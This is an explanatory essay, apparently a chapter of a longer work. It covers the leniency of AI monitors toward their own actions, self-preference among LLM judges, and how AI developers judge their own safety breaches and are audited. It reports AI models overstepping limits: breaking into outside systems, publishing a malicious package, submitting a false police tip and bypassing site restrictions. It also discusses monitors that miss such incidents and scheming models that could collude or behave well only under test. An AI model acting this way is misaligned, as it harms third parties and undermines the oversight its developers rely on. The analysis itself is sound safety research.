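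With another model's code, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-reply and follow-up formats. It is unclear which models were compared. In the text, Khullar and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor for both its own code and the other model's, but in the caption of the matching chart, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's. If the caption is right, some of the gap between 0.89 and 0.99 could come from using two different monitors. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 and 0.92 on a monitor's own code is safer evidence because it does not rely on comparison with another model's code.

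### What triggers the bias

Telling a model that it wrote a piece of code hardly changes how it rates that code. Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in the user's turn and attributed them to the model itself, another model, or no one. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The ratings fell much further when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier work.

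The results in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) are compatible in size with this finding, though they seem to contradict it. Ten newer models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rated one another's selections, which contained no writing style to recognise. Selections averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 when labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made them, and all ten judges gave higher ratings under the first label. A shift of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point out of ten is 5%. Telling a model who made something probably has a small effect on its rating, at least where quality is a matter of taste.

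The position of the text in the conversation has a larger effect. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which this rate is lower when the error is in the model's own answer. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28% of those in its own answer.

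Tsui traces this to the example conversations used to train such models, in which the typical answer never corrects itself. Training on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced the blind spot by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. The models often had the knowledge to fix the error but did not use it on their own text.

Tsui inserted errors that the models had not made. In Khullar and colleagues' coding tasks, the bias often shrank or vanished when another model had written the code, even if the code appeared in the monitor's own turn. The results may differ because Tsui asked the models only to carry on, not to check anything. It is also unclear how a model detects that a patch is its own.

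Longer reasoning does not reliably help either. Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning before it rated insecure code, and the bias did not change consistently. They did not vary what the model reasoned about. A general warning about bias also failed to help human bargainers, but listing the weaknesses of their own case made them much less biased. The same exercise might work on a monitor, and the effect of "Wait" gives some reason to try it.

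A model can be lenient when grading its own actions without protecting itself on purpose. AI safety researchers worry that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own aims, could collude with copies of itself by not reporting their misconduct. Khullar and colleagues think scheming is very unlikely to explain their results, but the effect on oversight is similar. Leniency is therefore not proof that a monitor is scheming, and a monitor may still be lenient after its developer has ruled scheming out.

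### Preferring one's own answers

Self-attribution bias, a change in how a model rates one action, differs from self-preference, a model's tendency to choose its own answer over another model's. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could recognise their own text better than chance, and that models trained to recognise it better also favoured it more.

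A model that grades its own work is right to choose its own answer when that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using questions with checkable answers. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 55% of the time. Where only one of the two answers was correct, about 97% of its votes for itself were justified. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they tended to choose their own wrong answer more often.

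Even this may not be favouritism, because a judge that could not solve a problem may find any plausible wrong answer convincing, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 models on general requests, where a panel of other models had decided which answer was worse. Size is in billions of parameters.

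| Model size | Preference for its own worse answer | Part left after the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest models were no more likely to choose their own bad answers than other models' bad answers. The largest model chose bad answers less often, but about half of its preference for its own was real favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues write in their introduction that a judge's uncertainty explains an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference across all their experiments. Their abstract gives the same figure for the self-preference that remains after the comparison, which is nearly the opposite, so the individual results are a better guide.

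Chen and colleagues found that AI judges favoured their own wrong answers less after long reasoning, while Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped little. Both findings could be right if reasoning mainly makes a judge better at spotting wrong answers in general.

### Favouring related models

Judges can also favour models from the same family, such as an older version from the same developer. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of nine AI judges with human ratings of 5,364 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B judged its own answers more harshly than those of other models. The effects were small, but a difference of 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1 was enough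 to change which of two leading models ranked higher.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges favoured answers from their own model family in all four open families they tested. They compared the support each family's answers got from related and unrelated judges, so a family could not look biased just because it wrote better answers. No judge rated its own answers. Related judges gave from 3.4 (Llama) to 8.4 (Gemma) points more support, on a scale where 50 is an even split. Text from related models was about twice as predictable to the judges, word for word, and controlling for this removed 61% of the family effect, so the bias may be largely a preference for familiar text.

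### Changing the judge's internal activations

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove a model's self-preference by changing its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose between its own summaries of news articles and GPT-3.5's. The researchers compared the activations behind biased and unbiased verdicts, then added a correction while the model was judging.

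The best-balanced correction reversed 97% of the verdicts in which the judge had wrongly preferred itself. It also reversed 47% of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly preferred itself and 50% of those in which the judge had rightly preferred GPT-3.5. Given 100 verdicts of each of these three kinds, it would fix 97 wrong verdicts and reverse 97 right ones. Further training on examples would fix 49 and reverse 19. A written reminder about self-preference fixed none. The first correction seems to have changed verdicts without making the judge better at judging quality.

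### Starting the monitor in a fresh conversation

The most useful remedy so far is to present the action to the monitor in a new conversation. This removes the format that produced the five-fold rise in approvals, and it works even if the monitor and the agent are the same model. In an online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar reported that models showed little systematic leniency towards their own code once the cues that they had written it were removed.

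Using a separate monitor requires extra computation, and the monitor may lack context. A developer can save money by giving it only the user's request and the final action. But the monitor may then classify forwarding a document as harmless because it was not given the email forbidding it.

A fresh conversation also cannot help a model catch errors it is unable to recognize. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, then showed them the same errors attributed to someone else. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

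Newer models do poorly on subtle errors too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to review finished code without telling them who had written it. Each broken piece of code had a working counterpart by the same author for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the broken code, while the three from OpenAI rejected 41% to 58% of the working code.

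Cuadron and Gupta summarise each reviewer's accuracy with Youden's *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the rates of mistaken acquittal and mistaken conviction. This is the quantity *(1 − a − c)* in the deterrence condition. No reviewer scored above 0.15. The village judge, who acquitted one in five of the guilty and convicted one in five of the innocent, scored 0.6.

That is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.99 in Khullar and colleagues' study. A difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each patch in one attempt, so many of the errors may have been obvious. Cuadron and Gupta's agents could test their code before submitting it, so the errors that remained were mostly ones they could not see. A monitor of finished work has to catch these remaining errors.

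### Using an unrelated model

Using a monitor from a different model family avoids both self-preference and favouritism towards related models. In practice, many AI reviewers are related to the AI whose work they review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counted 166,442 proposed code changes that GitHub's Copilot had both written and reviewed, compared with 21,022 that it had reviewed for other AI products. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own changes and 1.49 on the others. These averages do not suggest leniency, but they also do not show whether Copilot caught the serious faults.

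An unrelated reviewer can also make things worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one model drafted solutions to programming problems, and a second model reviewed the drafts and could change them.

| Author | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Working solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
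| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than its independence. A weak monitor that can only block actions would not break working code, but it would block a lot of it.

Different models also tend to fail at the same things. Cuadron and Gupta gave their ten agents 280 chains of 20 coding requests, with each request building on the code left by the last. All ten agents failed the same 16% of chains, or about 45, on the first attempt. If their failures had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one. A monitor that runs on a different model from the agent may therefore still miss the agent's errors.

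A capable reviewer can still be worth its price. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 listed its five most serious findings for each code change, and these included 71.9% of the known bugs, at a cost of $2.97. Adding human reviewers raised the share to 82.1%. These figures exclude false alarms, so the model may also have objected to sound code.

### Planting tests from the model's own output

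In the restaurant example, planted tests kept the till-counter honest by putting his wage at risk. A language model used as a monitor earns no wage, so the tests only measure how often it misses a violation. The developer can then adjust the pass mark or replace the monitor.

Self-monitors have to be tested on output from the model under review. A developer who tested a self-monitor on another model's code would measure an AUROC of 0.99, then deploy a monitor that scored 0.89 on the agent's own code. Many standard tests have this flaw because they use a fixed set of examples.

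The developer can easily collect broken code by running the agent on tasks with hidden tests and saving the patches that fail. Unsafe actions are rarer, but the developer can produce them with Khullar and colleagues' method, by hiding a harmful instruction in a file inside a closed test system and keeping the cases where the agent obeys. Saved examples should still reveal the bias, because Khullar and colleagues' follow-up format used patches the model had written earlier.

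The developer should then show each example to the monitor once in the format that the product uses and once in a fresh conversation. The difference between the two ratings measures self-attribution bias, even when nobody knows the right answer.

This roughly doubles the cost of testing, and a small test is imprecise. If a monitor really approves 10% of unsafe patches, a test with 100 of them will usually give an estimate between 4% and 16%. The developer also has to collect new examples whenever the agent's model changes. A scheming model might judge honestly whenever it recognises a test, so the examples need to look like ordinary work.

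### Monitoring long tasks

Missed errors do more harm in long tasks because later work builds on them. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of the 20-request chains. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. The agents usually stopped when their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a missed error.

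Sending one outside message after each failure, stating only that verification had failed, raised completion to 59%. The message came from hidden tests based on the original developers' work. These tests checked the code directly, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again. Starting a new conversation without the message did not help. When the experimenters wrongly rejected one correct piece of work in ten, completion fell by at most two points. Where a developer can run such a check, it is better evidence than any model's opinion of the code, but no such test exists for many harmful actions, such as leaking a document.

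Nobody has shown how self-attribution bias develops over a long task. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and Cuadron and Gupta began each request in a new conversation. The bias could grow as more of the record consists of the model's own work. It could also fade when the agent's software replaces old turns with a summary, which may no longer look like something the model wrote. To find out, a developer could pause an agent at several points in a long task, soon after it has obeyed a planted instruction, and ask the model to rate that action, both in the same conversation and in a fresh one.

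## How AI developers judge their own breaches

After testing its models and monitors, a developer still has to decide whether the results are good enough for a release. It usually uses its own safety framework, which names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. The company writes the framework, tests the model, and decides both whether the model has any of these abilities and whether the company has followed its own rules.

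OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out this arrangement. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees can report suspected breaches, which OpenAI itself investigates. Outsiders test a model under the framework only if OpenAI thinks the release calls for it.

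An AI developer that judges its own breaches is like a farmer in the village who inspects his own hedge under a rule he wrote. If the farmer finds a gap, he has to pay to mend it, much as a developer that rules against itself loses sales while it fixes the model.

Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (the cut-off is $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fortune, 2026). A company that breaks its own rules may therefore break the law, but it still chooses the rules and can change them. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group The Midas Project, that Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner framework to satisfy the law. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety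 thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. But the model had passed all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so the company could not rule it out and treated the model as High as a precaution.

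A High rating in cybersecurity triggers several precautions. The dispute concerns safeguards against misalignment, in which a model causes harm on its own initiative rather than by helping a malicious user. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and so had broken both its framework and SB 53.

OpenAI replied that it had never meant the safeguards to apply to every such model. In the system card, it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said that a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents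 and did not find them ambiguous.

The framework gives each side something to point to:

| Part of the framework | What it provides | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity ability | Requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, without mentioning autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Description of the risk, beside that list | Warns of models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
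| Entry on long-range autonomy | Requires a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High or Critical in any category | OpenAI's |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | Accepts proof that a model cannot act autonomously as one way of meeting the requirement | The Midas Project's |

The Midas Project seems to have the better reading, because the list of safeguards sets out what OpenAI must do. The appendix also supports this reading, because a model without autonomy would have no requirement to meet if OpenAI were right. But OpenAI's reading is not absurd, since the description of the risk explains why someone drafting the rule might have had only autonomous models in mind.

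Autonomy matters on both readings, but they differ on the burden of proof. On OpenAI's reading, the company needs no safeguards until it has evidence that the model is autonomous, whereas on The Midas Project's, it needs them until it has evidence that the model is not. With good tests, both readings would have led to the same conclusion, but OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on rough substitutes.

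The other evidence in the card is mixed enough that an impartial judge could reasonably have been unsure. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI itself wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But when Irregular, an outside security firm, tested it on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges.

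OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. It could not properly measure the model's autonomy either, but in that case it treated a lack of evidence as reason enough to go without the safeguards. The difference may be due to how much work each set of safeguards still needed. OpenAI had spent months building its defences against malicious hackers, so treating the model as High in cybersecurity did not delay the release. Its misalignment safeguards were less advanced. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for the report the framework calls for.

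OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. When Nolan reported the dispute, California's attorney general had not announced a ruling, and the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a question before a model is released. OpenAI's own reading of the law therefore governed the release, simply because the release was OpenAI's decision.

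The Midas Project is not a neutral judge either. It exists to catch companies breaking their promises, and people who investigate a case for one side tend to lean towards that side even when told to be fair.

A similar dispute followed in July, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the models, which OpenAI was using internally, seemed to him to have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's framework would then require the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One definition of Critical is the ability to plan and carry out "novel" cyberattacks on "hardened" targets when given only a high-level goal. Whether the model met this definition depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the method was, and OpenAI is again the first to decide both.

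### Developers that investigate their own models

The Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic initially judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, which seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation.

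In September Anthropic judged the models' conduct more harshly. It found that they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could do harm. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while publishing a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

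Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the steps that had led up to it, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Khullar and colleagues found a similar effect with code, where a model judged an action more accurately once it no longer appeared as the model's own. The bias can also spread to a monitor. In Anthropic's later tests, one type of monitor read the model's reasoning, accepted that the surroundings were simulated, and missed the incident. Other monitors, which could block actions as they happened, caught it.

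By Anthropic's own later account, its first judgement was too lenient. The company had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs, even though the models' conduct was what it was judging. Anthropic blames the error on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

Anthropic's first search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found while gathering records for METR, an outside group it had asked to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding any other incident as serious. Since AI judges sometimes favour models from their own family, it would be worth having an unrelated model recheck a sample. METR's agreement gives it access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks, so its investigators will not have to rely on Anthropic's summary.

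### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several in which Claude models submitted real government forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, or reached public data that normally costs money. Anthropic described most of this as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

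While practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police website's form for tips about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The website flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the detectives.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. A company can overlook one form among millions of actions without any bias, but it also chooses how hard to look for its own mistakes.

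Anthropic said that these events had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier intrusions. A new US government body that oversees AI called the conduct an unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. As in the motorcycle case, the accused party took a milder view of its conduct than the injured party did.

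However, Anthropic was describing the damage, the police were objecting to the delay, and the federal body was describing the conduct itself, so all three could be right. Unlike in the World Trade Organization disputes, no neutral arbitrator has valued the harm.

Anthropic imposed a sanction on itself by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This probably makes some tests less realistic, so the sanction is costly in the sense used for human punishers. It is not independent, because Anthropic chose it and can lift it.

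### When developers rule against themselves

Developers sometimes decide against their own interests. Anthropic replaced a mild verdict with a harsher one and published the transcript of its worst incident. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September. OpenAI also invites outsiders to test its models for dangerous abilities, review its methods and try the models on specialist tasks. Its openness contributed much to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because critics drew on weaknesses that the company had described in its own system card.

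Holding back a finished model would be stronger evidence, because it is expensive. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model is deceptive, and the company postpones the release. A company that always acquitted itself would have released the model, so this developer's rate of mistaken acquittal must be below 100%. We could infer little else from the decision. A biased judge can still convict when the evidence is overwhelming, and bias matters most in close cases like GPT-5.3-Codex. Customers might also have abandoned a deceptive model, in which case the delay would have served the company's commercial interest as well as safety.

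Nobody can work out how biased developers are by counting the breaches they report. Suppose one developer commits ten breaches and reports all of them, while another commits 100 and reports ten. The public sees ten reports from each. Measuring the bias would require the total number of breaches, including those that nobody noticed or that the developer excused. Outsiders discover some incidents themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one that the UK AI Security Institute found in its own tests of Mythos 5. But such cases are too few to show how many remain hidden.

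Public disputes are also a skewed sample, but in the other direction. Watchdogs look for decisions that seem wrong and rarely write about the ones that seem right. They also have more to criticise when a company publishes detailed rules and results, so an open company can look worse than a secretive one.

In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues could measure false reports because engineering colleges repeated the readings. An outside panel could check a developer's decisions in a similar way. It would receive a random sample of them, including ones that nobody had questioned, with all the evidence but without the developer's verdict. Among the cases the panel judged to be breaches, the share the developer had excused would be an estimate of *a*, the rate of mistaken acquittal in the deterrence condition. The panel could also make mistakes, but it would not share the developer's commercial interest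 in the verdict.

### What happens after an outside evaluation

Leaders of six large AI companies promised in September 2026 to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have much less power than the companies and may have conflicts of interest. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular, for example, ran the test environments in incidents involving models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and all three companies are its clients. Gujarat's auditors had much the same conflict of interest before the reform.

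Even an honest evaluation achieves little if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how often companies publicly acted on what outsiders found. The researchers identified 1,120 separate findings about advanced models in 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

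Most of these findings did not call for a response, but the researchers counted 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

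The study found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments seldom intervened either. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 influenced policy and only one led to binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of problems that companies left alone, because a company might fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the share without any response would fall to 43%. Some evaluators may also warn a developer privately, so that it fixes the problem before anyone publishes a finding. And a company that rejects a finding may have good reasons, since evaluators make mistakes.

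The study is better evidence about accountability. For 86% of the serious findings, an outsider cannot tell from the public record whether the company fixed the problem, disagreed or did nothing. This is much like a village where a neutral inspector examines every hedge but farmers never have to answer his reports. Proposals for licensed verifiers and legal penalties are meant to close this gap.

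### Sincere bias, commercial interest and unclear rules

A developer may read its rules leniently because it sincerely believes that reading, because it wants to avoid the burden of a stricter one, or because the rule is unclear. Better drafting would help with an unclear rule, and a penalty might deter a company that knowingly bends a clear one. Neither remedy would do much about a developer that is sure it has followed the rules.

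Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, as writing that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The pressure was commercial because, if a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic might have had to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. He may be right, but people in the bargaining experiments also thought they were immune to bias.

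Unclear rules alone should lead developers to be too strict with themselves at times, as well as too lenient. OpenAI, for example, resolved its doubts against itself when it decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Watchdogs rarely publicise such decisions, so the known cases probably make developers look more consistently lenient than they are.

Even clear rules do not always settle whether a developer has broken them. Gallagher describes a framework in which the developer xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The precise threshold left xAI no room to dispute the score, so it argued instead that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

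Sincere bias is the hardest for outsiders to establish. Anthropic's mild verdict in July looks more like an honest mistake than a calculated one, because the company later corrected it in public. But it had agreed to let METR investigate, which gave it a reason to correct the mistake before METR did.

The explanations can also combine. In the motorcycle experiments, people came to believe the interpretation that suited them, but only if they knew their role before reading the file. OpenAI wrote its rule on misalignment safeguards by April 2025 and explained its intended meaning ten months later, when it had a model to release. If notes from the original drafting tied the safeguards to autonomy, OpenAI probably just worded the rule badly. If the narrower reading first appeared in early 2026, bias or commercial interest would be more likely, and staff messages from those weeks might show whether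 the people who adopted it believed it. An attorney general can demand such records, but a watchdog can use only what the company publishes.

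## Independent verifiers and penalties for AI developers

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development 'Limits'*. The state alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards, and it cites the attack on Hugging Face. A court can rule independently of OpenAI, but only long after the event. Several proposals would have an outside organisation examine developers while they build and test their models. The proposals differ over who chooses that organisation, who pays it and what happens when it finds a fault.

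### The proposals and their status

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify the safety and security claims of the most advanced AI developers and compare their practices with relevant standards. The auditors would see confidential material and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI assurance levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on what the company says and looks at risks across the company. They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

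Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only a level 4 audit could rule out that the developer had deceived the auditor about something important, so a developer that handed over 50 test runs and held back the worst one might still pass a level 1 audit. The levels measure only how much an auditor can find out, and an auditor with excellent access may still be lenient with a client.

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government holds to the safety outcomes it wants. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, reports mixed progress in US states. A California bill that would have protected certified developers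 from some lawsuits failed this session. Virginia is studying the model, and Connecticut has passed a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would make IVOs compulsory for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking it by 1 December and might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when any bill that has not passed must be reintroduced.

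Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates attacked it, and four days later Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of it. John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz also have a Senate draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

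Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge, in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it.

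| | Auditing proposal | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the verifier | The developer, under terms meant to stop it shopping for leniency | The developer, among licensed IVOs | The developer, among evaluators that certify themselves | Unspecified |
| Who pays | Unsettled; alternatives to payment by the developer need urgent study | The developer | The developer may, if the fee does not depend on the result | Unspecified |
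| What the verifier may see | Confidential material, in proportion to the assurance level | All information reasonably necessary, unredacted | Broader access than in the FRONTIER Act, according to one lawyer | Unspecified |
| Who can halt a model | Nobody | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Nobody |
| Who checks the verifier | A new body with power to withdraw accreditation | The Commerce Department, which can revoke licences | No licensing authority | The proposed committee, perhaps |

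### Hiring one's own referee

The Institute for Law and AI objects to IVOs because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. This would give IVOs the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's pollution auditors had before the reform.

Banning payment by results does not solve this. Suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. Honesty then costs the IVO $3 million on average, even though its fee for this year's report is the same whatever it finds. The FRONTIER Act bans payment by results for a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. It leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department.

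Anthropic's draft is more exposed to this problem because evaluators would not need a licence. In Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, made the case for competition in July, before the essay appeared. It argues that a law that prescribed one way to test AI would soon be out of date, whereas competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. The FRONTIER Act would hold them all to one public standard, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unsound. On this view, an IVO should compete on the quality of its tests, because being too lenient would put it out of business.

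Whether that threat works depends on the chance of discovery. Let *q* be the chance that the government discovers an IVO's leniency and revokes its licence, *L* the value of the licence, and *b* the business that leniency protects. Leniency does not pay when

*q × L > b*

With *b* at $3 million and a licence worth $40 million, *q* has to exceed 7.5%. If leniency is discovered only after a disaster, *q* might be 1% in any year, and a lenient IVO would lose just $400,000 on average. But if the government rechecked one report in five and spotted leniency half the time, *q* would be 10% and the average loss would be $4 million, enough to outweigh the gain.

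So Fathom's answer could succeed, provided somebody repeats the verifiers' work. The FRONTIER Act allows the Commerce Department to order extra assessments to validate an IVO's findings, but it doesn't require a regular sample or a different IVO for the second assessment. The department may also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs can do the work, because the developers would have nobody else to hire.

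Other checks on IVOs are weak. Congress's audit office would report each year on how independent they were, but could not punish them. The bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

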